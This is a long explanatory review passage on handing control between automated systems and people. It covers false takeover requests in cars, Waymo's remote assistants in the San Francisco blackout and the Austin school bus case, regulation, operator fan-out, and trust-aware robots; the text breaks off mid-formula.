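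Tests with a real car on a track also suggest that missing requests are a more urgent danger than false ones. In TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), 36 people rode in a car that either gave a false request or made an error without warning. The errors were running a stop sign, drifting into the opposite lane and swerving around an imaginary obstacle. Both distracted and watchful drivers took control successfully after the false request. Without a warning, 58% to 89% of takeovers by distracted drivers failed, depending on the situation, as did 24% to 61% of those by people who were supposed to be monitoring.

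In *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), the vehicle-testing company DEKRA describes a follow-up it ran with the same university. Forty-nine people read, worked on emails or did similar tasks while a hidden safety driver steered with a joystick. After several uneventful laps, some got a takeover request with no apparent cause, and others got one with the message "sensor malfunction". In both groups, the share of time spent watching the traffic and the car's controls rose from 35% to about 44%. The false request did not reduce trust significantly more than the explained one. Because everyone got a request, the extra watching may be a reaction to any request, not just to a false one.

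A few minutes later, the car drifted towards oncoming traffic without warning the driver. Nobody took over both safely and in time. Six people recovered late, and 40 acted too late or not at all. The requests had made people somewhat more watchful, but not nearly enough to catch a failure that came without a warning.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that found serious harm from false alarms exposed people to many of them and made the cause hard or impossible to find.

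| Experiment | False alarms each person met | Could people check for a cause? | Effect of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 32 in 80 trials | Yes, on a gauge that was hard to read | Much slower responses to correct alerts |
| Lees and Lee | 12 in 27 minutes | The alarms had no cause to find | Lower trust, less braking at real hazards |
| Ayoub and colleagues | 4 in 8 requests | Yes, by looking at the road | No significant loss of trust |
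| Chen and Liu | 1 to 6 per drive | Yes, by looking at the road | No significant delay at the next takeover |
| DEKRA | 1 | No apparent cause | About the same as an explained request |

The consequences of responding also differed. Dixon's students had to check whether a moving needle was outside its limits while the target drifted away. In a simulated Level 3 car, a false request interrupts a game of Tetris for a few seconds, while a miss may leave the driver facing an obstacle. This makes misses much harder to overlook than they were on the gauge, so Dixon's explanation for why false alarms do more damage may not apply to cars.

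Some takeover systems make it hard for drivers to refuse a request. In the experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, the automation switched itself off at every request. Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver ignores a request comes to a stop, so even a driver who thinks the request is false has a good reason to take the wheel. The cry-wolf effect may then appear as a late or careless takeover instead of a refusal. Trust ratings would not measure this, and most of these experiments report little about how well people drove after a real request that followed several false ones.

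### Explanations, graded urgency and uncertainty

Drivers tolerate alarms they understand, but explaining each takeover request has shown little benefit in direct tests. In a simulator experiment with 40 drivers, half got an explanation after each of three takeovers. Those drivers felt that they understood the system better, but they trusted and accepted it no more than the others did, and their trust fell after a takeover for roadworks. All three requests were real, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation repairs the damage from a false one. DEKRA's "sensor malfunction" message didn't help noticeably either, perhaps because drivers have little reason to trust a car with a faulty sensor. A message that names something the driver can check, such as a cyclist who has turned off the road, might work better, but these experiments didn't test one.

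Graded urgency makes most false requests less intrusive. With the illustrative detector, a car could give a quiet notice at the lower threshold and a full takeover request at the higher one. About 70% of the full requests would then signal a real hazard. But 66 hazards would get only the notice, as would more than 19,000 harmless stretches. Only about one notice in 290 would signal a real hazard, so drivers would have good reason to ignore the notices.

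Experiments on graded requests have tested parts of this idea. Naujoks and colleagues found that false alarms with sound reduced compliance, which is a reason to save sounds for likely hazards. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 people used a simulated car approaching motorway exits, and requests that progressed from information to a warning and then a command led to more trust and less workload than a single request. Because exits are predictable, this result is weak evidence about false requests. Early alerts that only ask drivers to watch the road are a milder form of grading. In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that everyone looked up at these alerts, but fewer people seemed to get their hands and feet ready after an alert that had led to nothing.

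A car could also continuously display an estimate of its ability to drive itself, so that a takeover request doesn't come as a surprise. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Tove Helldin and co-workers, drivers who saw such a display took control faster when they needed to, though they trusted the automation less. Both effects may be desirable if the automation is unreliable. The display helps only if the driver looks at it and the estimate is accurate, and software may report high confidence even when it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

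### Months of use

Brief simulator sessions show little about how people treat requests after months with the same car. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system and got 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about one false alarm a week, whereas Lees and Lee's participants got 12 in less than half an hour. Drivers might forget weekly false alarms, or they might slowly learn to dismiss the sound. Kaß found that responses weaken with repetition, which makes the second outcome plausible, but that finding also comes from simulators.

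Owners, unlike volunteers in an experiment, can also stop using the system. The records that Regulation 157 requires could show whether drivers who have had many needless requests respond less often to later ones, or rarely switch the automation on. Researchers would first have to work out which requests were needless, and they may not be able to do so from the recorded cause, because a car that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle will record an obstacle.

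## Waymo's remote assistants: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus

A driver who doubts a takeover request can check the road through the windscreen. When one of Waymo's driverless cars needs help, it sends a request to a remote assistant in an operations centre, perhaps on another continent, who may have been helping a different car a minute earlier.

### How a request works

Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and the car's software can't determine whether it is parked or about to move. The car sends a request, and a dispatch system assigns it to a free assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant sees views from the car's cameras and a computer model of the scene, then answers the question or suggests a path around the lorry. The car's software still does the driving and decides whether to use the advice. In one example from Waymo's letter to Senator Edward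 Markey (2026), a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Assistants don't watch cars between requests. According to the letter, an exchange usually lasts seconds, and the car resolves most requests itself before an assistant responds. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though it has built a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph.

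About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels between three and six metres in that time, which would matter a great deal to someone steering it remotely. The delay matters much less when the car is stopped and the assistant needs several seconds to answer anyway.

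### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explained a few days after the blackout that the company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new.

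The times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and the other the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
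| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city logs more incidents involving driverless cars than at any other time that day |

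Waymo does not explain why its cars coped for five hours and then needed so much help. The sun set at about 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret. The car at the substation was in the way well before the surge in requests for help, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not go on without outside help, as the state defines it. Some cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The company told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks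 had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers had moved two, but the city's records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

Callers to Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had to wait. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

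### How a backlog builds

Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived each minute or how long each one took, but an example with round numbers shows how quickly a queue can grow. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can clear 140 a minute. They keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits a little over four minutes (600/140). If demand then falls to 100 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute, so the assistants need another 15 minutes to catch up.

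The example assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate no matter how long the queue gets, but a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. If San Francisco's 829 cars had produced all 200 requests a minute while moving, the backlog would have levelled off at about 180 cars, each waiting a little over a minute. Much longer waits would require heavier demand, slower answers, fewer assistants certified for the question, or a badly run queue.

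In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the delays came from how requests for help were queued. He has seen driverless-car companies sort and assign requests poorly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures from the blackout also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Assistants may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, and a system that treats every car separately cannot identify which ones.

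Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because the software was cautious enough to request confirmation at junctions it could usually cross safely, and Waymo had not planned for hundreds of cars doing this at once. Staffing for average demand works when cars need help at unrelated times, but during a power cut many need it at the same time.

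Waymo could stop the backlog in the example from growing either by raising the number of assistants on duty from 70 to 100 or by cutting requests from 200 a minute to 140. Most of the changes it has described aim to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and staff get an alert when questions about dead signals surge. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption and said it had also improved staffing for large incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

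The drawback of asking remote assistants for confirmation less often is that the car relies more on its own judgement at a junction full of confused drivers. Waymo says its cars crossed thousands of signals without incident, which suggests that most of the confirmations were unnecessary but doesn't show how many crashes the rest prevented.

### Waiting without a time limit

A car under Regulation 157 waits at least ten seconds for its driver to take over and then begins to stop. Waymo's cars had already stopped, and the company said in its filing that they wait until an assistant answers. The handback therefore had no time limit, and the cars did nothing else when no one answered. Waymo told Markey in its letter that a car that loses its connection can drive on and find a place to pull over. During the blackout, however, the connection worked but the assistants were busy, according to the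 company.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its safety requirements cover an assistant who never responds, in which case the lorry would take a safe action such as pulling off the motorway. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to get out of a risky position. He is right about the dependence, whichever level applies. A stationary car can stop an ambulance from reaching a patient, even though it seems safe to its designers because it can't hit anything.

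### The Austin school bus

In Austin, Texas, a remote assistant answered promptly enough, unlike in San Francisco, where answers came too late, but the answer was wrong. The following account is from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

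The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo already knew its cars had trouble with school buses. Austin's school district had been reporting such incidents since the start of the school year, and in December the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In this case, though, the car behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it the wrong input.

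### What someone called in cold can judge

The assistant had been out of the loop until the question arrived. That should matter less here because the vehicle was stationary and the assistant had only to perceive the scene, not predict what the children would do. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered incorrectly, but several features of the task could make such a mistake more likely.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the assistant's mistaken "no". It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "no" could be an answer to either. Other drivers were also going past, which might have suggested that the bus was about to leave. Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which could discourage a second look. If most questions of this kind are about buses with their signals off, assistants will also come to expect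 a "no". In the laboratory study of road scenes that the NTSB cited in its report on Ford, people often missed things they rarely saw.

Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated picture. This is unlikely at the usual delay of 150 milliseconds, because the stop arms stayed out throughout. Investigators have not yet published the connection data, so an unusually long delay remains possible.

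### Should the car act on the answer?

Every company that replied to Markey said that its cars would not follow dangerous advice, but the Austin case shows a gap in that assurance. A car's software can check a suggested path against sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But when it sends a remote assistant a factual question because its own estimate is uncertain, it has much less to check the answer against.

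It still has its own estimate, however, and can combine that with the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 70%, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5%.

The answer should therefore change the car's estimate a great deal. But if passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. At 4.5%, it should stay where it is and ask a second assistant. A second "no" would bring the chance just under 0.1% if the two judgments were independent, but two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. If the software's initial estimate had been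 99%, a single "no" would still leave a 67% chance that the signals were active.

Always trusting the sensors over the person would also be a mistake. The person is most useful when the sensors are wrong, such as when a broken stop arm sticks out from an empty bus. A car that rejected every answer that conflicted with its sensors could stay stuck behind that bus. During the blackout, Smith raised the similar possibility that the cars had refused everything the assistants suggested, although Waymo's later account points to the backlog instead.

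A sensible rule would let the car accept advice to wait from anyone but require stronger evidence before acting on advice to go. Second opinions take up assistants' time, and seeking one at every dark signal in San Francisco would have made the backlog worse, so they suit rare questions where a wrong answer could kill someone. The NTSB has not published what the Austin car's software had concluded about the bus, so it isn't clear how strongly the assistant's answer contradicted the software.

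### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published the results in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report found that none of the companies would say how often people help their cars. Only Waymo uses assistants overseas and has a large share of assistants without an American driving licence. Delays vary widely between companies. The report also found that the Austin case casts doubt on the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice.

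The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles get remote assistance. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that raw counts would reveal little about its cars, since the cars resolve most requests without an answer from an assistant. It did say that requests per mile had fallen. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that the figures could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies count differently. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

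May Mobility has a point about counting, since a request to check whether a back seat is clean shouldn't count the same as a question about a school bus. This calls for agreed definitions rather than secrecy. The most useful figures for judging these handbacks would be how long cars wait for an answer when demand is high, how often assistants are wrong, and how often the car acts on a wrong answer. San Francisco wants similar details about stalled cars, including where they stopped and for how long, and objects to companies treating them as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo claimed confidentiality for its blackout figures at a hearing on 9 January. Waymo released some of them three weeks later.

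The report's concerns about overseas staff are less convincing. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies, with worst cases of 333 for the robotaxi company Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second to reach the Philippines is small compared with the several seconds a person takes to answer. The concern about licences is more reasonable, because rules such as those for school buses differ between countries. Waymo says it trains its overseas assistants in local road rules, and the one wrong answer the report describes came from Michigan.

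Tesla is the exception to the industry's general rule against remote driving. It told Markey that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Markey asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the whole industry and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Rules in California, Germany and Britain

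Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that the robotics researcher Missy Cummings said the blackout showed the need to regulate remote assistance. California adopted new rules four months later, on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* separates remote assistants, who give information or advice, from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving in real time. Assistants must hold a valid driving licence, though the text doesn't say it has to be American, and must be trained and certified for each type of request they handle. They must also be able to bring a car to a controlled stop and keep it there.

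A company must explain to the state how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs. In its safety case, it must also report average and maximum delays. The section on assistants doesn't limit the number of cars per assistant or how long a car may wait for an answer. A company could therefore describe its staffing in full and still have too few assistants for the next blackout, unless state officials question its assumptions about surges in requests.

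The requirements for emergencies are more precise. Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required companies seeking a permit for driverless cars to certify that they answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. They must also direct their fleets, within two minutes of an official's message, to leave or avoid an area. In December a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first sent such a message about a fire. Under the new rule, the cars would get an instruction much sooner, but a car stuck in traffic might still be unable to obey it.

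Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a human "technical supervisor", who can switch a vehicle off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it, and must put itself in a safe state instead. This rule would cover a path that leads into a cyclist, but it helps less when the software doesn't recognise the danger, as in Austin. Germany has also allowed remote driving under a separate trial ordinance since December 2025. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee vehicles that have nobody in charge on board, but the licensing scheme is not yet in operation.

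### The freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Walford's (2026) *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* reported that the state acted because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Neither report mentions remote assistance, so they give no evidence that it contributed to the order, but they don't rule out that an assistant was involved in one of the incidents.

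An earlier recall suggests why assistants may have had no chance to help. In May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones of closed freeway lanes. According to Walford's description of the company's filing, their software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Nothing prompts a car to send a question about a closure it hasn't recognised, and because assistants don't watch cars between requests, nobody else is likely to notice in time.

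## One operator for several robots: the cost of switching in

Waymo's remote assistants answer questions and leave the steering to the car. A remote driver, or the operator of a field robot that can't free itself, takes the controls and needs to know much more about the scene. If one person looks after several machines, every handback also takes attention away from the others.

### What a remote driver is missing

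Remote drivers usually work from video and can't feel the car brake, lean or skid as a driver inside would, as DLR (2025), Germany's aerospace centre, explains. They see only what the cameras cover. Someone who connects after the car has stopped also hasn't seen the last half-minute, and may not know that a cyclist has just disappeared behind a van. The video reaches the remote driver late, and the car responds late to their steering.

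Giving remote operators the information they lack doesn't always help. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) found that people watching driving videos had worse situation awareness when they also had a rear-view feed. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people made faster and more accurate decisions with 360-degree video in a headset than on a screen. This may be because a headset lets people look around naturally, while a rear-view feed gives them another display to check.

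*A Motion for No Motion* compared driving inside a vehicle with remote driving at low speed, with and without simulated motion. Motion feedback did not significantly improve remote driving, which remained significantly worse than driving from inside. Motion cues may matter more at higher speeds, where the forces are larger.

### How much delay people can tolerate

Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested delays typical of mobile networks. Twenty-nine students drove a simulated city route with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake, once with a delay of 50 milliseconds and twice with a delay of 150. On one of the 150-millisecond drives, a display marked where the car would really be. Neither the longer delay nor the display significantly changed completion times or workload.

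There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three in each of the two conditions at 150 milliseconds. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 29 drives per condition the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. The result is evidence that people can keep control at 150 milliseconds, but weaker evidence that the delay is harmless.

Longer delays cause clearer problems. The table adds a test with a real vehicle, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), and two earlier simulator studies that Musicant and colleagues review.

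| Delay | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | Simulated city | No significant change from 50 ms |
| 250 ms | Simulated highway | Significantly worse driving |
| 500 ms | Simulated unmanned ground vehicle | 30% slower, with 148% more deviation from the path |
| Up to 750 ms | Steering of a real vehicle over 5G | Researchers judged it safe only below 20 km/h |

At 500 milliseconds, a predictive display cut the deviation by 35%. The 750 milliseconds in the road test included the time the vehicle's steering system took to respond, so a faster network alone would not have removed the delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier findings that remote drivers cope better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones, probably because they can learn to allow for a constant lag.

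Practice also improves remote driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed records of remote drives in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. Remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience.

The delay experiment in the simulated city provides little evidence about handbacks, because its participants were driving from the start of each run. A remote driver who takes over a stopped car has to understand the scene before steering delay matters. The time this takes limits how many machines one person can supervise.

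### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out a simple way to estimate that limit. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. The estimate, which they call fan-out, is

number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

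Suppose each robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. While one robot works, the operator can help four others, so the estimate is that one operator can manage 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. If the operator also needs 15 seconds to understand what is happening, interaction time doubles to 30 seconds and the estimate falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning that plan into commands. Better controls shorten only the last step. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining an understanding of each robot's situation probably limited fan-out the most, however capable the robots were.

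The formula also shows why companies prefer remote assistance to remote driving. In one study of remote driving, interventions lasted 161 seconds on average. If a car needed one after every ten minutes of autonomous driving, the estimate would be fewer than five cars per operator. If the operator instead only answered the car's request for help, and did so in 30 seconds, the estimate would be 21.

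Neglect time can be a misleading target for designers. A slower robot can go longer before it next needs help, but it may also get less done. A more capable robot may need more elaborate instructions, which lengthens interaction time and can cancel the gain.

### Why the estimate is usually too high

The basic formula assumes that the robots are independent and that each gets help as soon as it needs it. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state the assumption of independent tasks in their work on robot teams. This assumption fails if one robot blocks another, if two have to cooperate, or if a common cause such as a power cut stops many at once.

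Queues form even when the robots work independently. At the estimated limit the operator is always busy, so the formula holds only if each robot needs attention just as the operator finishes with the previous one. The table shows the effect of letting neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions, a standard assumption in queueing theory).

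| Robots | Interaction time | Robots working, perfect rotation | Robots working, random times | Average wait for help, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 s | 4.0 | 3.2 | 19 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 2.0 | 1.6 | 24 s |
| 5 | 30 s | 2.0 | 1.9 | 66 s |

The last row shows what happens when a manager plans for one operator to run five robots but leaves out the time it takes to understand each situation. More than half of the robots are standing still at any moment. How much that matters depends on the job, since a robot waiting in a warehouse aisle costs money, while one waiting on a level crossing could kill someone.

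Operators also misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In the example above, an operator who checks every 30 seconds on robots that can work alone for 60 can manage three of them instead of five. An operator who waits 90 seconds leaves each robot idle for 30. In their study, the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could run, and their new model predicted the number better.

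Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reached the same conclusion from three experiments. Commanding robots in groups let people run more of them but made it harder to see and direct any one robot, which is a serious drawback when a single robot is in trouble.

Measured limits depend heavily on the task. Olsen and Wood tested the equation with simulated robots in *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots in Olsen and Wood's search task levelled off at about eight, but it found no such plateau in some other tasks.

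### Experiments on switching between robots

In a simulated game of capture the flag, participants supervised four or eight partly autonomous robots. They were slower when they switched to a different kind of action than when they repeated the last one. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated, but the number of robots did not affect the delay. Because the participants chose when to switch, some of the delay may have been time spent deciding. The result still undermines the assumption that designers can lengthen neglect time through automation without changing interaction time.

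Choosing the next robot for the operator doesn't remove the difficulty of switching. Another pair of experiments compared showing operators every alarm with directing their attention by presenting alarms one at a time. Operators who saw one alarm at a time did worse than the researchers had predicted, perhaps because switching is harder when someone else picks the moment. Olsen and Goodrich had anticipated a related problem, that an operator sent to a robot may not know why it needs attention and so takes longer to understand its situation.

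Interruptions can increase workload without significantly changing performance, so an operations centre that measured only errors would miss the increase. In a third experiment, people monitored mobile robots while fault repairs or text messages interrupted them. Their performance depended on the number of robots and did not change significantly with the interruptions, but they found the work harder when interrupted, especially by messages.

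The type of help makes a large difference to waiting times. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) had 23 people guide automated cars past roadworks using three methods, with up to four requests at once. Cars waited longer with all three methods as requests increased. They waited least with path planning and most with trajectory guidance, regardless of the number of requests. Path planning could therefore allow one person to look after more cars without improving the cars' software.

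### Robots that ration their requests

A robot can also reduce switching by choosing when to request help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, does this for robots that learn by imitating people. A person demonstrates a task, then takes over when the robot has trouble, and each takeover gives the robot new examples to learn from.

The robot tests its situation for novelty and risk. To measure novelty, it runs several versions of its control program, each trained on a different sample of the examples. If their outputs differ widely, the situation is probably unlike anything in training. To measure risk, another model estimates how likely the robot is to complete the task from its current position. The second test matters because a familiar situation can still be risky, such as when the robot is holding a peg at the edge of a hole.

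The user sets a target for how often the robot asks for help, such as in 10% of situations. The software then uses the novelty and risk scores from the robot's recent work to set thresholds that match the target. The robot may still exceed it, because later work may be harder. Once a person has taken over, the robot gets control back only when the risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the request and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's. Without the gap between those two risk levels, control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

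The method's measure of the burden on the person counts each switch:

burden = number of interventions × (time to switch in + average length of an intervention).

If switching in takes 15 seconds, ten interventions of 5 seconds take the operator 10 × (15 + 5) = 200 seconds. Two interventions of 25 seconds give the robot the same 50 seconds of help but take only 2 × (15 + 25) = 80 seconds.

With a person available to help, robots using the method completed every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task. In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, their scores in the game were 58% higher and the robots got 80% more done. These are large gains, but the study was small, and a mistimed request in a simulator can't hurt anyone. A robot also won't request help if both tests miss the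 danger, which can happen when it is confidently wrong, like the Waymo cars that didn't recognise a closed lane.

The Berkeley group extended the idea to fleets in 2022 with Fleet-DAgger, a method for choosing which robots should get help when there are too few people for all of them. In simulations with 100 robots, the best version achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the comparison methods.

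More recent work has reduced the need for human help. *AURA* (2026) tested a wheeled robot that shares control with a person on 16 pavement routes totalling about 2.8 km. The robot needed less human operation and fewer emergency interventions per 100 metres than three alternatives. Reporting both figures is good practice, since a robot can need little human operation overall but still require many short, disruptive switches.

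*Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a single robot learning four manipulation tasks. In the task that demanded the most of the operator, handling a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work. Ten such robots would occupy one operator about 31% of the time, but if requests came at random, about a quarter would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. The paper warns that its averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

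### Delivery robots in Seoul

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, has used delivery robots around a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. It began with four and now has more than 20, working 14 hours a day. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start.

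Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. The company says interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. If each intervention takes as long as before, needing help an eighth as often would raise the fan-out estimate from three robots to about 17, because neglect time would grow from two interaction times to 16. Better robots could therefore account for much of the improvement, and shorter interventions or the end of continuous watching could account for the rest.

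The robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. They now travel more than 7,000 km a month in total, so the remaining 0.8% is a little under 2 km a day. But distance understates how much the robots depend on operators, because a robot waiting for an operator covers no distance. The company's figures don't include how long robots wait or how often operators make mistakes.

One person can now cover roughly the whole fleet, which leaves little spare capacity if heavy snow stops several robots at once. Most of these stops would only make a meal late, but a robot that stops halfway across a pedestrian crossing needs an operator much sooner than one waiting outside the shop.

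## Trust-triggered switching and handbacks in stages

Trust-triggered switching moves control between person and machine according to an estimate of how much the person trusts the machine. Robots that limit their requests for help instead base each request on their own situation, such as how unfamiliar it is. In research on trust-triggered switching, trust means the person's expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and something could go wrong. Switching this way is attractive because people who distrust a machine may interrupt it needlessly, while people who trust it too much may stop watching it.

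### A robot that asks for help when trust is low

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tested such a scheme with a simulated robot that takes items off grocery shelves. For each item, the robot either tries alone or asks its supervisor to move its arm with a joystick. If it tries alone, the supervisor can let it continue or interrupt and do the job by hand. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, which have an obstacle in the way. The team scores 3 points for an item the robot collects alone, 1 point when the robot asks for help and nothing for an interruption. It loses 4 points for a failure.

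In the model, trust is either high or low. The software can't observe trust, so it estimates the probability that trust is high. It updates the estimate after each item, based on whether the item was hard, whether the robot asked for help, and how the attempt ended. An interruption counts as a bad experience. Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 students, who each supervised 71 attempts, to estimate how trust changes.

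| Event on a hard item | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds alone | 64% | 0% |
| Robot asks for help | 13% | 0% |
| Robot fails | 12% | 33% |

The robot's success with an easy item did nothing to restore supervisors' trust, but its failure with one turned high trust into low 71% of the time. Supervisors with high trust let the robot try a hard item 94% of the time, compared with 43% for those with low trust.

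The resulting rule is simple. The robot never asks for help with an easy item, and it asks for help with a hard one unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. Most of this rule follows from the scoring. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard item is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. If b is the probability that trust is high, the supervisor lets the robot continue with probability 0.94b + 0.43(1 − b), so an attempt is worth

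1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b) points.

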